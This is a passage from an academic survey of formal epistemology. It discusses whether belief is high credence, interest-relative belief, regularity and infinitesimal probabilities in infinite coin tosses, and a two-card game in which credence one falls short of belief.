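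Guesses like this are much weaker than the state Greco described. Weatherson, in *Belief*, another chapter of the 2024 book, discusses a television panellist who says, "I think Tranmere will win", about a football competition with many teams. The panellist may consider Tranmere the most likely winner but still very unlikely to win, and wouldn't plan anything around a Tranmere win. Dorst accepts that there may be an important attitude that involves ruling out the alternatives, but denies that this attitude is belief. The dispute is therefore partly about which state should be called belief, and partly about whether the stronger state is anything more than a high credence.

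### Lottie's ticket

In *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, Williamson (2020) uses a lottery to argue that outright belief differs from any high credence. Lottie has a ticket in a fair lottery with 10,000 tickets and one winner. She knows that her ticket's chance of losing is 0.9999, and her credence that it will lose is the same. Out of caution, she avoids forming a belief about whether it will lose, and it wins.

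Williamson argues that Lottie has made no mistake. She believed that the chance of losing was 0.9999, and she was right. If having that credence had amounted to believing that her ticket would lose, she would have been mistaken, because the ticket won. Her credence was therefore not a belief that the ticket would lose. The same argument works with a million or a billion tickets, so raising the threshold doesn't avoid it.

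Ross and Schroeder (2011) make the same point in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, borrowing an example from Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath in which someone has a credence of 0.99 in a falsehood. If we taunt this person for being wrong, they can reply that they took no stand on whether the proposition was true, but only called it very probable and gave some probability to its being false.

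A Lockean won't accept that Lottie avoided forming a belief, because on the Lockean thesis her credence already is a belief. So describing her as cautious doesn't settle the matter. The argument depends on whether she made a mistake, and Dorst appeals to ordinary speech on that question. Someone whose friend holds a lottery ticket may well say, "I think it will lose." If the ticket wins, that person was mistaken, though nobody would blame them.

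Weatherson offers a case that doesn't use the word "think". Marie, a scientist, knows that an event has a 0.999 chance of happening. When her assistant asks whether it will happen, she says that it probably will, but that there is a one in a thousand chance that it won't. The event doesn't happen, yet Marie seems to have nothing to take back. This shows that she could have a very high credence without committing herself to the event's happening. It doesn't show that she lacked the belief that it would happen, in Dorst's weaker sense of "belief".

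If a higher credence isn't what Lottie lacks, something else must distinguish her from a person who believes that the ticket will lose. Williamson thinks it is a disposition to rely on the proposition by using it as a premise in deciding what to do. Lottie relies on the premise that her ticket has a 0.9999 chance of losing. Someone who relied on the premise that it will lose could conclude that keeping it is pointless and throw it away. Lottie can't reach that conclusion, because her premise leaves open that the ticket is worth a fortune. (Williamson argues that even a credence of exactly one isn't enough for belief, using an infinite series of coin tosses that later discussion will need.)

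People sometimes have practical reasons for being like Lottie. A juror may grow more and more confident that the accused is guilty as the evidence comes in, but hold off on believing it until the lawyers have finished. People also rely on things they don't believe. Engineers use Newton's mechanics although they know it is strictly false, because they believe it is close enough to the truth for their purposes.

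Williamson adds that the disposition to rely on a proposition comes in degrees and may weaken as the stakes rise. But if a person relies on something every day and stops when their life is at stake, it isn't obvious whether they still believe it at that moment.

### Taking something as given

Weatherson's answer is that they don't. On the interest-relative view, what a person believes depends partly on which questions they are interested in at the time. Weatherson begins with two fans of the Boston Red Sox, a baseball team that won the World Series in 2004. Each can have one of two free bets:

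- Bet A pays $50 if the Red Sox win this year.
- Bet B pays $60 if the team that won in 2004 wins this year.

Sully takes bet B at once because it pays more if the Red Sox win, and neither bet pays if they don't. This weak dominance reasoning works only because he takes it as given that the Red Sox won in 2004. Mack thinks the year was very likely 2004 but isn't quite sure. He works out that bet B is probably better and takes it too, but unlike Sully, he hasn't left out the possibility that another team won in 2004.

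Weatherson proposes that a person believes *p* only if they would take *p* as given in some possible decision, as Sully does. This explains why nobody believes that the next roll of a die will land on 1, 2, 3 or 4. The probability is 2/3, but a sensible person would not ignore 5 and 6 in any decision. An earlier version of Weatherson's theory required only a credence above 0.5 when nothing of current interest depended on the proposition. On that version, someone idly watching a stream would believe that the die will land on 1, 2, 3 or 4. Weatherson changed the theory partly because Ross and Schroeder had objected to results like this.

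According to Weatherson, to believe *p* a person must also be disposed to give the same answer to every question that currently interests them, whether or not we add "if *p*". Suppose Erwin has read that the Battle of Agincourt was in 1415. If we ask him how many full centuries have passed since the battle, he says six. If we ask how many have passed *if the battle was in 1415*, he also says six, and for the same reasons, except that he no longer needs to supply the date himself.

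Now suppose that Erwin can bet the welfare of all humanity, for a tiny gain, that the battle was in 1415. He shouldn't take the bet, but he should take it if the battle was in 1415, since he would then be certain to win. Because these answers differ, Erwin doesn't believe that the battle was in 1415 while he is considering the bet. Without the restriction to questions of current interest, nobody would ever believe that the battle was in 1415, because a question like this always exists.

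The question that matters is the one the person thinks they face. In Weatherson's example, Coraline is offered a bet that wins her $1 if the battle was in 1415 and loses her the sum written on a slip of paper if it wasn't. The sum is a billion dollars, but she is convinced that it is ten dollars. She treats the bet as a free dollar and accepts. She still believes that the battle was in 1415, and Weatherson thinks this belief is rational, unlike her belief about the sum.

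### Stella's penny

Ross and Schroeder use an example to show what is wrong with making belief depend on stakes. Stella is extremely confident that steel is stronger than Styrofoam, but she refuses a bet in which she wins a penny if she is right and dies if she is wrong. If she values her life at $10 million, the bet is worth taking only if she thinks the chance that Styrofoam is at least as strong is about one in a billion or less.

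On Greco's view, Stella had credence one that steel is stronger than Styrofoam until she heard the offer. If she then starts to take seriously the possibility that it isn't, her credence falls below one and she loses the belief. On the Lockean thesis with a fixed threshold of, say, 0.9, she believes it throughout, but her credence is too low for this bet. Weatherson agrees with Greco that she loses the belief, but on the interest-relative view her credence needn't have changed. She loses the belief because "Should I take the bet?" and "If steel is stronger than Styrofoam, should I take the bet?" now matter to her and have different answers.

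Ross and Schroeder find it implausible that a bet could make Stella lose her belief. They defend a principle they call Stability, according to which a fully rational person doesn't start or stop believing a proposition just because their desires or their confidence about other matters change, unless the change is evidence for or against that proposition.

The offer of a penny gives Stella no evidence about steel. Another of their examples has much lower stakes than death. Sarah has an almond butter sandwich, a tuna sandwich and a peanut butter sandwich in the fridge, and she likes them in that order. She can recognise the tuna but can't tell the other two apart by looking. A friend has told her that the one on the right is almond butter. Suppose that her credence in what her friend said stays at 0.95 while her preference for almond butter over tuna gradually weakens. Once it is less than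 a nineteenth as strong as her preference for tuna over peanut butter, the sandwich on the right is no longer worth the risk. If belief required enough credence to act on, Sarah would stop believing that the sandwich on the right is almond butter merely because she liked almond butter less.

Weatherson accepts that Stella's loss of belief is not an intuitive result, but argues that every alternative is worse. These six claims can't all be true:

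1. Stella believes that steel is stronger than Styrofoam.
2. She believes that if steel is stronger than Styrofoam, she will win a penny and lose nothing by taking the bet.
3. If claims 1 and 2 are true and she considers whether she will win a penny and lose nothing by taking the bet, she will believe that she will.
4. She prefers winning a penny and losing nothing to getting nothing.
5. If she believes that she will win a penny and lose nothing by taking the bet, and prefers that to getting nothing, she will take the bet.
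6. She won't take the bet.

Claims 2 and 4 are stipulated in the story, and everyone agrees on claim 6 as long as Stella is rational. Claim 3 requires only that she draw a very simple conclusion from two of her beliefs. That leaves claims 1 and 5. Weatherson rejects claim 1. Ross and Schroeder keep it, so according to Weatherson they must reject claim 5 and say that Stella rationally turns down something she wants and believes she can have for free. A Lockean with a fixed threshold must also reject claim 5, because Stella's credence that she would win the penny and lose nothing is as far above the threshold as her credence about steel.

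Ross and Schroeder can explain why claim 5 would fail. They hold that to believe a proposition is, at least in part, to have a default disposition to treat it as true in reasoning. People need such dispositions because they can't consider every possibility, or even stop to consider which ones to ignore. But it would be dangerous if nothing could override the disposition, so people stop treating a proposition as true when they plainly see what they would lose by being wrong. Stella still has the disposition while she looks at the bet, but it is overridden, so for the moment she treats the strength of steel as merely very probable.

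This account doesn't identify belief with any level of credence, and Ross and Schroeder use a trip to a video shop to show why. Renzo has to return a DVD and can take a $3 train that will certainly get him there on time, or a $2 train that has an even chance of making him late and costing him a $5 fine. The average costs are $3 and $4.50, so he takes the $3 train. Suppose he also allows for a 0.0001 chance that the scanner will reject his ticket and make him pay twice. The average costs become $3.0003 and $4.5002, so he still takes the $3 train. His credence that the scanner will accept his ticket is high enough for him to act as if it will, but he hasn't taken it for granted, since he included the chance of rejection in his calculation. Weatherson agrees that someone who reasons like this doesn't believe that the scanner will accept the ticket.

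Stability also fits the purpose that Ross and Schroeder give to belief. If beliefs save effort, it would be wasteful for Stella to give one up whenever someone offered her a silly bet and form it again a minute later. She can keep the belief and ignore it for a minute. Weatherson replies that people switch easily, predictably and without any sense of shock between taking something as given and thinking it merely probable. Weatherson therefore thinks it reasonable to count the switch as a change of belief, but is less confident of this than of most of the book's other claims.

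The two accounts agree about how Stella reasons and what she does. They disagree about whether she still believes that steel is stronger than Styrofoam while she refuses the bet, and her answers might not settle it. If we asked her then whether she still believed it, she would probably say, "Of course." If we asked whether she would lose anything by accepting the bet, she would probably say, "Almost certainly not."

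## Probability one without certainty

Stella's credence that steel is stronger than Styrofoam is extremely high but below one. A Lockean who doesn't want to count her as a believer can say that the threshold for belief is higher still. Nobody can say this about a thinker whose credence is exactly one, because no threshold is higher than one.

Suppose a machine will toss a fair coin once a second forever. The coin could land heads every time, since nothing about one toss prevents the next from landing heads. An endless run of heads has to begin with *n* heads, so its probability is at most 1/2ⁿ for every *n*. If probabilities are ordinary real numbers, the probability of an endless run of heads is therefore zero, and the probability of tails at some point is one.

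Nora's credences match these probabilities. But she hasn't ruled out an endless run of heads, and she withholds belief that the coin will ever land tails. Because Lockeans are committed to regularity, they can't allow that someone like Nora is possible. They have to say that she believes tails will come up, even if she thinks she is withholding that belief.

The Lockean is committed to something stronger than regularity. With a threshold of 0.9, someone who doesn't believe that tails will come up has a credence below 0.9 that it will, and so a credence above 0.1 in an endless run of heads. A higher threshold makes this minimum smaller, but never zero. Regularity is the part of the commitment that holds at every threshold, so a single counterexample would refute every version of the thesis, as well as the simple view that credence one is belief.

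A Lockean might reply that Nora believes tails will come up but isn't certain of it. Easwaran, whose version of regularity is about certainty, also doubts that belief requires certainty. But every other endless sequence of heads and tails also has probability zero, so on this reply Nora would have to believe of each sequence that it won't occur, although one of them will. In a lottery with a hundred tickets, a Lockean can avoid the parallel result by raising the threshold for belief above 0.99, but no threshold avoids it here. The result is just as awkward for the simple view, which guarantees consistent beliefs for any finite number of propositions but not for all the endless sequences together.

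### A bet that can only lose

Abner Shimony, an American philosopher and physicist, published a betting argument for regularity in 1955. According to *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (1968), he defined a person's betting rates as strictly incoherent if someone could choose stakes at which the person "can at best lose nothing" and would lose something in at least one possible case. Philosophers later called betting rates without this defect strictly coherent.

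Nora's credences seem to have the defect. She could be offered a bet in which she loses $1 if the coin lands heads for ever and wins nothing if it ever lands tails. The break-even credence, *L*/(*W* + *L*), is 1/(0 + 1), which is exactly one. Nora has that credence, so the bet's expected value for her is zero, and by the usual standard it is fair. Yet it would be silly to accept a bet that she could lose and could never win. The argument's conclusion is that no rational person has credence one in anything that could fail.

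Nora could say that the mere possibility of a loss is nothing to worry about, since this bet, unlike a Dutch book, doesn't guarantee one. Easwaran thinks that this would mean accepting a counterintuitive conclusion, and instead rejects the assumption that a bet with an expected value of exactly zero must be fair. We could assume only that a bet is worth taking when its expected value is above zero, and make no assumption about bets whose expected value is exactly zero.

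The ordinary Dutch book argument still works after this change. Someone with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain values a £1 ticket on each at 60p, so they should be glad to buy both at 59p. They pay £1.18 and get back £1, losing 18p whether or not it rains. But we can't make Nora's bet more attractive in the same way. If we pay her a penny to take it, she gains a penny when the coin lands tails, so it is no longer a bet that she can't win. The argument for regularity therefore fails without the assumption about expected values of exactly zero.

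A defender of regularity cannot insist that every bet has an exactly fair price in ordinary money. Suppose Nora's credence in the endless run were above zero but smaller than every positive real number. Any positive price for a ticket that pays $1 if the run occurs would then be too high, and a price of zero would be too low.

The American philosopher David Lewis also complained that credence zero makes people stubborn. If Nora starts with credence zero in the endless run and updates in the usual way, her credence will still be zero after a million heads in a row. That does look stubborn, but it barely helps to give the run an *infinitesimal* credence, one greater than zero but smaller than 1/*n* for every positive whole number *n*. A million heads would multiply that credence by 2 to the power of a million, and the result would still be infinitesimal. As Easwaran points out, defenders of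 infinitesimals therefore can't fairly make this complaint.

### Half of itself

The bound of 1/2ⁿ shows that the endless run is less probable than any positive real number. This leaves room for an infinitesimal, and in 1980 Lewis and Brian Skyrms both proposed using infinitesimals to save regularity. Williamson (2007), in *How probable is an infinite sequence of heads?*, offers an argument that closes the gap:

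1. Let *x* be the probability that every toss lands heads, starting with the first.
2. The run of heads from the second toss onwards is the same kind of event, an endless series of tosses of a fair coin that all land heads. It only starts a second later. So it also has probability *x*.
3. For the full run to occur, the first toss must land heads and so must all the others. The first toss has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads and is independent of the rest, so *x* = 1/2 × *x*.
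4. The only number equal to half of itself is zero, so *x* = 0.

Infinitesimals don't help, because they obey the same arithmetic. Half of a positive infinitesimal is a smaller infinitesimal.

Most of the controversy is about step 2. The philosopher Colin Howson objected that the two runs are different kinds of event, because they differ in structure as sets of possible sequences. The full run of heads contains one sequence, while the run from the second toss onwards contains two, since the first toss could land either way.

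Parker replies in *Symmetry Arguments Against Regular Probability* that Williamson was comparing physical events rather than the sets that represent them in a mathematical model. A person who wins the lottery may or may not have tuna for lunch, but we don't have to describe the win as "winning with tuna or winning without it". Likewise, the first toss is irrelevant to whether the later tosses all land heads.

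Parker also argues for step 2. If the laws of physics are the same at all times, and an event's chance depends only on those laws and on local circumstances, then two events that differ only in when they happen have the same chance. Our credences should match the chances we know about. Someone who rejects step 2 must therefore say that the laws change with time or that something else affects chances. Neither claim is absurd, but each is a large assumption to make just to preserve regularity.

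Ruth Weintraub, another philosopher, accepted a cost of this kind. It is easiest to see with a second fair coin, which starts a second after the first coin and then keeps time with it. There are now three runs of heads to compare:

- the first coin's run from its first toss
- the first coin's run from its second toss
- the second coin's run from its first toss

The second coin seems exactly as likely to land heads every time as the first coin, since it is the same process started later. It also seems exactly as likely to do so as the first coin is to land heads on every toss from its second onward, since those tosses happen at the same moments. But if these probabilities are above zero, the first coin is twice as likely to land heads on every toss from its second onward as on all its tosses, so one of these judgements must be wrong. According to Easwaran, Weintraub rejects the first and holds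 that the second coin is more likely than the first to land heads every time. This view is consistent, and no experiment could refute it, because the difference is infinitesimal. But it is hard to see how starting later could make a fair coin more likely to land heads every time.

Perhaps we can't compare the two coins' runs at all. We may feel sure that neither run is more likely than the other, but they still might not be equally likely, and Easwaran doubts that intuition can distinguish these two cases. On this view, the first coin's later run can be more likely than its full run, while the second coin's run is neither more nor less likely than either. Weatherson finds this reply somewhat plausible for people who rank propositions without assigning numbers, but suspects that a version of Williamson's argument still works against Lockeans who adopt it.

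The reply can't justify giving each run a single positive probability. Any two numbers, including infinitesimals, are either equal or one is larger, so propositions with numerical probabilities can always be compared by how probable they are. The reply preserves only the idea that an endless run of heads is more likely than a contradiction, and Easwaran keeps that idea while giving all three runs probability zero.

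People who distrust eternal coins may prefer another argument Parker discusses, which needs only one dart throw that picks a random point on a circle. We mark a point on the circle, then another point one radian (about 57 degrees) further round, and so on for ever. No point gets marked twice, because no whole number of radians adds up to a whole number of turns. If we rotate the collection by one radian, each point moves to the place of the next, so the result is the original collection without its first point. If the throw is perfectly symmetrical, the rotation can't change the probability of hitting the collection. Removing the first point therefore doesn't change that probability either, so the probability of hitting the first point is zero. A defender of regularity has to reply that a perfectly symmetrical throw is impossible. Parker admits that real throws probably aren't perfectly symmetrical,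 and that no accepted physical principle guarantees that one could be. Still, it would be odd for a theory of rational confidence to rule one out.

These arguments make a good case that Nora's credence in tails at some point should be one. Even if they fail, infinitesimals don't help an ordinary Lockean much. A credence only infinitesimally below one is above every real-number threshold below one, such as 0.9 or 0.9999. Nora would still count as believing that tails will come up, unless the threshold were itself infinitesimally close to one. Infinitesimals would help the simple view more, since its defenders could say that she lacks the belief because her credence falls just short of one.

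### The sure dollar

Suppose Nora can have either a sure dollar or a tails ticket, which pays $1 if the coin lands tails at some point. With ordinary credences, both have an expected value of $1. The choice has the same form as the one between the two dart tickets, and many people would take the sure dollar. Three well-known extensions of probability theory favour the sure dollar.

One is to use infinitesimals in spite of Williamson's argument. Let ε be Nora's infinitesimal credence in the endless run of heads. The expected value of the tails ticket, in dollars, is

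(1 − ε) × 1 + ε × 0 = 1 − ε

This is less than 1, so Nora should take the sure dollar. But if the tails ticket pays $1.01, its expected value is 1.01 − 1.01ε. Since 1.01ε is smaller than any fraction of a cent, the ticket is now worth more than the sure dollar, and she should take it.

The infinitesimals in this debate usually belong to the *hyperreals*, a number system Abraham Robinson developed in the 1960s. Easwaran objects that hyperreal probabilities are too fine-grained. If each of the three runs has a positive hyperreal probability, the second coin's run must differ in probability from at least one of the first coin's two runs, and nothing about the coins seems to justify the difference.

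It is also unclear which infinitesimal ε should be. The hyperreals include infinitely large whole numbers, so we can try to imagine *N* tosses, where *N* is infinitely large. If all *N* land heads, so does every ordinary toss, so the endless run should be at least as probable as 1/2 to the power of *N*. This lower bound would make the run's probability greater than zero, but it would also rule out every infinitesimal value, because for any infinitesimal we choose, some infinitely large *N* makes the bound greater. The endless run would have to be more probable than every infinitesimal and less probable than every positive real number, and no hyperreal number lies in between.

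Easwaran traces the trouble to the calculation. We use mathematical induction to show that *N* heads have a probability of 1/2 to the power of *N*, going from each number of tosses to the next. In the hyperreals, induction doesn't apply to the collection of ordinary whole numbers, so it can't give us the probability of heads on all and only the ordinary tosses.

A defender could say that people have infinitesimal credences, whether or not anyone can calculate them. Easwaran replies that a person's credences depend on physical facts, which we can describe with real numbers. If some credences were hyperreal, a function would have to turn those real numbers into hyperreal ones. Standard set theory can't prove that any such function exists without the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain sets exist without giving a way to construct them. Easwaran finds it implausible that the link between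 brains and credences is that complicated.

This last argument is less secure than the others. The axiom of choice may be true, in which case the functions exist. Whether one of them could connect brains with credences is a question about minds as much as mathematics. Easwaran allows that someone might also deny that all physical quantities are real numbers. The argument applies only to hyperreals, not to every number system with infinitesimals, and it does not rule out using hyperreals as a convenient tool.

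### Several levels of probability

*Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) keeps ordinary numbers but gives each person a list of probability functions instead of one. To compare two options, the person calculates their expected values with the first function. If these are equal, the person uses the second function, and so on, much as we alphabetize two words by their second letters when their first letters match.

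Their example is a die that might land on an edge. The first function gives each of the six faces a probability of 1/6 and each edge a probability of zero. The second gives each of the twelve edges a probability of 1/12. One bet pays a prize if the die lands on face 1. Another pays $1 if it lands on face 2 or on any edge. The first bet is better if its prize is more than $1, and the second is better if that prize is less than $1. If the prize is exactly $1, the bets tie under the first function, and the second function breaks the tie in favor of the second bet because that bet also pays on edges. No prize makes the two bets equally good, so we can't measure the value of the extra chance of winning on an edge by finding a prize that balances them.

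In Nora's case, the first function assigns probability one to the coin landing tails at some point, and the second assigns probability one to it landing heads forever. The sure dollar is worth $1 at both levels. The tails ticket is worth $1 at the first level and nothing at the second, so Nora takes the sure dollar. If the ticket pays $1.01 instead, it is worth more than the sure dollar at the first level, so Nora takes the ticket and the second level doesn't affect her choice.

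Blume and colleagues prove that a person who follows this rule never chooses a weakly dominated option, provided that every case has a positive probability at some level. The condition is needed because if neither function gives the die any probability of landing on a corner, the person won't care about a bet that pays only on a corner. This condition is similar to regularity, except that the positive probability can come at any level. Easwaran regards whether the theory satisfies regularity as mostly a matter of terminology, since it depends on whether we count only the first number as a person's credence.

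Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, shows that this method is equivalent to using infinitesimals when the number of possible cases is finite. He suggests reading a pair of probabilities as the first plus ε times the second, where ε is infinitesimal.

### Supposing the coin never lands tails

The remaining method uses conditional probabilities. The usual definition of the probability of *A* given *B* is the probability of both divided by the probability of *B*. When *B* has probability zero, this ratio is undefined. Karl Popper and others proposed treating conditional probability as basic instead. The probability of an endless run of heads, given an endless run of heads, is then one, even though the unconditional probability of such a run is zero.

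This lets Nora compare her two options in the only case where they differ. If the coin lands heads for ever, the sure dollar is worth $1 and the tails ticket is worth nothing. Their expected values are otherwise equal, so she takes the sure dollar.

To turn this into a general ranking of propositions, we need a rule about what to suppose. *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity* (Thong, 2023) attributes to de Finetti a rule that compares two propositions on the supposition that exactly one of them is true. For Nora, the propositions are "tails at some point" and "tails at some point or heads for ever". Exactly one is true only if the coin lands heads for ever. On that supposition, the first has probability zero and the second has probability one, so the second ranks higher.

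Easwaran suggests supposing instead that *at least* one is true. This ranks the endless run of heads above a contradiction, as it should. But this rule can't explain Nora's choice, because it ranks her two propositions equally. The second is certain to be true, so supposing that at least one is true adds no information, and both still have probability one.

Easwaran's other suggestion works better. It ranks one proposition above another if it has a higher probability, or if it is true in every case where the other is true and in at least one more. But the second condition is just weak dominance applied to propositions. Whenever it holds, a $1 ticket on the higher-ranked proposition weakly dominates a $1 ticket on the other. We could just as well say that Nora is equally confident in both propositions and uses weak dominance to break the tie.

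### Finer confidence or a tie-breaker

To tell these descriptions apart, we need a choice in which neither option dominates the other. Thong gives one as a counterexample to both of Easwaran's rules and to de Finetti's. Suppose a dart lands at random on a line from 0 to 1. One ticket pays $1 if it lands between 0.1 and 0.2, including 0.1 but not 0.2. Another pays $1 if it lands between 0.8 and 0.9, including both endpoints. Each has a probability of 0.1 of paying. Neither dominates the other, because they never both pay.

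Thong argues that anyone who thinks a possible event is always more likely than an impossible one should be more confident in the second ticket. If both stretches included their endpoints, they would be equally likely. Taking the point 0.2 away from the first stretch removes a possible way of winning, so the first ticket is less likely to pay. None of the three rules gives this result, because the two probabilities are equal, neither stretch contains the other, and each has a probability of 1/2 whether we suppose that the dart lands in at least one of them or in exactly one.

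If Nora took the sure dollar because of a finer degree of confidence, we might expect her to prefer the second dart ticket too. If she was only using weak dominance to break a tie, she has no reason to prefer it. Preferring the second ticket seems much less natural than preferring the sure dollar. People notice when a ticket might fail to pay and the alternative can't, but they need some theory to care about a missing endpoint elsewhere on the line.

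But the tie-breaker has its own difficulty. Suppose we add the missing endpoint to the first ticket. The improved ticket weakly dominates the original, so it is better. But neither of them dominates the second ticket, and all three have the same expected value. If Nora regards the second ticket as exactly as good as each of the others, she ought to regard those two as equally good, and she doesn't. So she has to say that the second ticket is neither better nor worse than the others, but not exactly as good either. Easwaran says the same about the likelihood of the two coins' runs, and this answer would also block Thong's argument, which requires the two full stretches to be equally likely, not just impossible to rank.

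A defender of finer confidence can handle the dart tickets more easily, but needs more formal machinery. Halpern describes someone who gives each of two states a probability of 1/2 at the first level but gives all the probability to the first state at the second level. This person prefers $1 on the first state to $1 on the second, although neither bet dominates the other, but switches if the second pays slightly more. Conditional probabilities alone cannot produce these preferences. So the formal methods are not just different notations for one hidden quantity, and Nora's choice of the sure dollar gives us no reason to credit her with attitudes this fine.

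The tie-breaker is therefore the better explanation of Nora's choice, but she can see that the sure dollar dominates the ticket only if she still treats the endless run of heads as possible. We can't tell whether she does from her credence of one. Someone else might have the same credence but have ruled the run out, and would have no reason to prefer the sure dollar. Weatherson doubts that weak dominance gives people a reason to choose when they know that the case that makes the difference won't arise, and this doubt becomes important in a game with only two cards.

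A Lockean has to say that Nora and this other person both believe that tails will come up, and that only one of them is certain of it. That view is possible, but it means they differ in certainty in a way that no credence can express, which is uncomfortable for someone who hoped to explain belief with credences alone.

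## A two-card game in which credence one falls short of belief

Weatherson describes a game that needs only two people, four cards and two dollars. The example is a reply to Lockeans who might hope that cases like Nora's arise only in infinite scenarios, since nobody can toss a coin forever.

Ada and Ben each have a green card and a red card, and each plays one of them without seeing the other's choice. If they both play red, they get nothing. Otherwise they get $1 each.

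| | Ben plays green | Ben plays red |
|---|---|---|
| Ada plays green | $1 each | $1 each |
| Ada plays red | $1 each | Nothing |

Each player cares only about their own winnings. The payoffs and both players' rationality are common knowledge, meaning that both players know them, both know that both know them, and so on. Weatherson called the game Red-Green in 2016 and Up-Down in 2024, after replacing the colours with arrows.

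Green is the obvious card to play, since it always pays $1. Weatherson argues that a rational spectator should have credence one that Ada will play green but should not believe that she will.

### Solving for a probability

Whether to take a sure $1 or a gamble that might pay $4 usually depends on how likely the gamble is to pay. In a game, we can sometimes work this out. Suppose the gamble pays only if another player gives up a sure dollar for nothing. A rational player won't do that, so we should take the sure $1.

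A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's possible moves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), it is controversial whether these probabilities describe a player who deliberately randomises or the other players' uncertainty about what that player will do. Weatherson follows Stalnaker in reading them as uncertainty. On this reading, giving probability one to Ada playing green need not mean concluding that she will.

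The argument for credence one has five steps:

1. Given what everyone knows about the game, there is exactly one rational credence to have that Ada will play green, and exactly one to have that Ben will.
2. Ada and Ben face the same problem, so both credences are the same number, *x*.
3. For Ada, green is worth $1, and red is worth *x* × $1 + (1 − *x*) × $0 = $*x*.
4. If *x* is below 1, green is worth more than red, so Ada, being rational, will definitely play green.
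5. In that case *x* should have been 1. So *x* can't be below 1.

A second argument is that the spectator can't know that Ada will play green. Suppose the spectator could know this. The only grounds for it are that Ada is rational and understands the game, and the same is true of Ben, so Ada could know that Ben will play green. She would then know that she will get $1 whichever card she plays, and would have no reason to prefer green. But then the spectator can't know that she will play it.

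Weatherson adds that people shouldn't believe what they know they can't know. The spectator can follow both arguments, and so should have credence one that Ada will play green but shouldn't believe that she will. If this is right, the spectator, like Nora, is a counterexample to both the Lockean thesis and the simple view.

### What supports credence one

The first argument reaches *x* = 1 by elimination. If *x* is 1, red is also worth $1, and Ada's expected winnings give her no reason to play green. We would normally be unsure what someone in that position will do. But we can't settle on a credence of 1/2 that she will play green, because if that were also the right credence to have about Ben, she should definitely play green. Only credence one avoids undermining itself in this way, and so far we have no reason to accept it except the assumption that some credence must be right.

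Step 2 rules out some stable ways of playing the game. Suppose Ada always plays green and Ben always plays red. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither could do better by switching cards alone. Ada would lose her dollar, and Ben would gain nothing. A couple who had played many times might settle into this pattern. But if Ada and Ben are strangers, nothing indicates which of them should play red, and Weatherson needs only one such pair for his argument.

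Step 1 is an instance of Uniqueness, the view that a body of evidence makes exactly one credence in a proposition rational. Weatherson doesn't accept Uniqueness in general, and tries to do without it. Suppose the spectator has a small positive credence that Ada will play red. Ada maximises her expected winnings, so she would play red only if she had credence one that Ben will play green. The spectator must therefore think that Ada might be completely confident about Ben, even though matching evidence leaves the spectator less than completely confident about Ada. Weatherson finds it odd that one rational person could treat a possibility as infinitely less likely than another does on matching evidence.

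Suppose Ben thinks there is some chance that Ada will play red, so he plays green. Ada is certain that he will play green, so she doesn't mind which card she plays. Their credences differ, but each of them acts sensibly given their own. This difference is odd, but people who reject Uniqueness already accept that rational people can respond differently to the same evidence. Without Uniqueness, then, the case for credence one is much weaker.

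### Playing safe

The second argument faces a different objection. Green weakly dominates red, since it pays the same if Ben plays green and more if he plays red. Perhaps that gives Ada a reason to play green even when the expected values are equal. If it does, the spectator can know what she will do.

Weatherson replies with a dilemma. Suppose we could know that rational players will play green. If we compare the two cards only in the cases Ada leaves open, we have to leave out Ben's playing red, because she knows he won't. In the remaining case both cards pay $1, so neither dominates the other. But if we include cases Ada knows won't arise, it is arbitrary to include only Ben's playing red. He might play a blue card, which pays Ada $2 if she has played red and costs her $1 if she has played green. Ada knows he has no blue card, but we are supposing that she also knows he won't play red.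 Once we include the blue card, green no longer dominates red.

In the 2024 version, Weatherson explains this in terms of risk. People avoid weakly dominated options because choosing one seems needlessly risky. Red is risky in the sense that Ben might do something Ada knows he won't do. But green is also risky in that sense, because the payoffs might not be what she knows them to be.

Stalnaker does use weak dominance to solve some games, but in these the players' beliefs about the payoffs are more secure than their beliefs about each other. For example, they may have common knowledge of the payoffs but only a justified, true belief that everyone is rational. It then makes sense to guard against an irrational opponent before worrying about a mistake in the rules. Most real card players are in this position, since they can see which cards are on the table and have met people who play badly.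 Weatherson's reply depends on stipulating that Ada knows that Ben is rational just as well as she knows the payoffs, which makes the game nearly as idealised as the endless coin tosses.

There is another difficulty even if we accept the stipulation. The dilemma is about what Ada should do if she could know that Ben will play green. According to Weatherson, she can't know this, so for all she knows Ben might still play red, and green weakly dominates red. Later in the 2024 book, Weatherson accordingly says that it would be irrational for her to be indifferent between the cards. But then the spectator can reason that Ada is rational, that rational players prefer green, and that she will therefore play green. If that reasoning gives the spectator knowledge, Ada can know the same about Ben, and she again has no reason to prefer green.

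### Common knowledge and weak dominance

Game theorists have found the same circle in other games. Hillas and Samet (2020) illustrate it in *Dominance rationality* with a game between two players, here called Rosa and Carl. Rosa chooses top or bottom, and Carl chooses left or right. The first number in each cell is Rosa's payoff.

| | Carl plays left | Carl plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa plays top | 2, 1 | 3, 0 |
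| Rosa plays bottom | 2, 0 | 2, 1 |

Top weakly dominates bottom, so it seems Rosa should play top. If Carl knows that she will, he should play left. But if Rosa knows that Carl will play left, she gets 2 either way, so she no longer has the reason to prefer top that the argument started from.

Samuelson (1991), in *Dominated Strategies and Common Knowledge*, proves that for a game with this structure, assuming common knowledge that the players choose by weak dominance leads to a contradiction. In Samuelson's model, a player who chooses this way treats a move as acceptable if and only if no other option weakly dominates it, given what the opponent might do. The contradiction is not very surprising. We usually avoid weakly dominated moves because we can't be entirely sure what an opponent will do, whereas knowledge, as Samuelson understands it, involves "a degree of certainty surpassing even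 that of a probability-one belief". *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* likewise concludes that this kind of caution is inconsistent with common certainty.

Red-Green escapes the outright contradiction. Another of Samuelson's examples has different payoffs but the same pattern of dominance, and its results carry over. If both players know which cards are acceptable to each of them, there are only two possibilities:

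- Green is the only acceptable card for Ada, while Ben may play either.
- Green is the only acceptable card for Ben, while Ada may play either.

In the first case, Ada has to play green because Ben might play red, and Ben can play anything because he knows that Ada will play green. The players can't both know that green is the only acceptable card for each of them, because Ada would then know that Ben will play green, which would make red acceptable to her.

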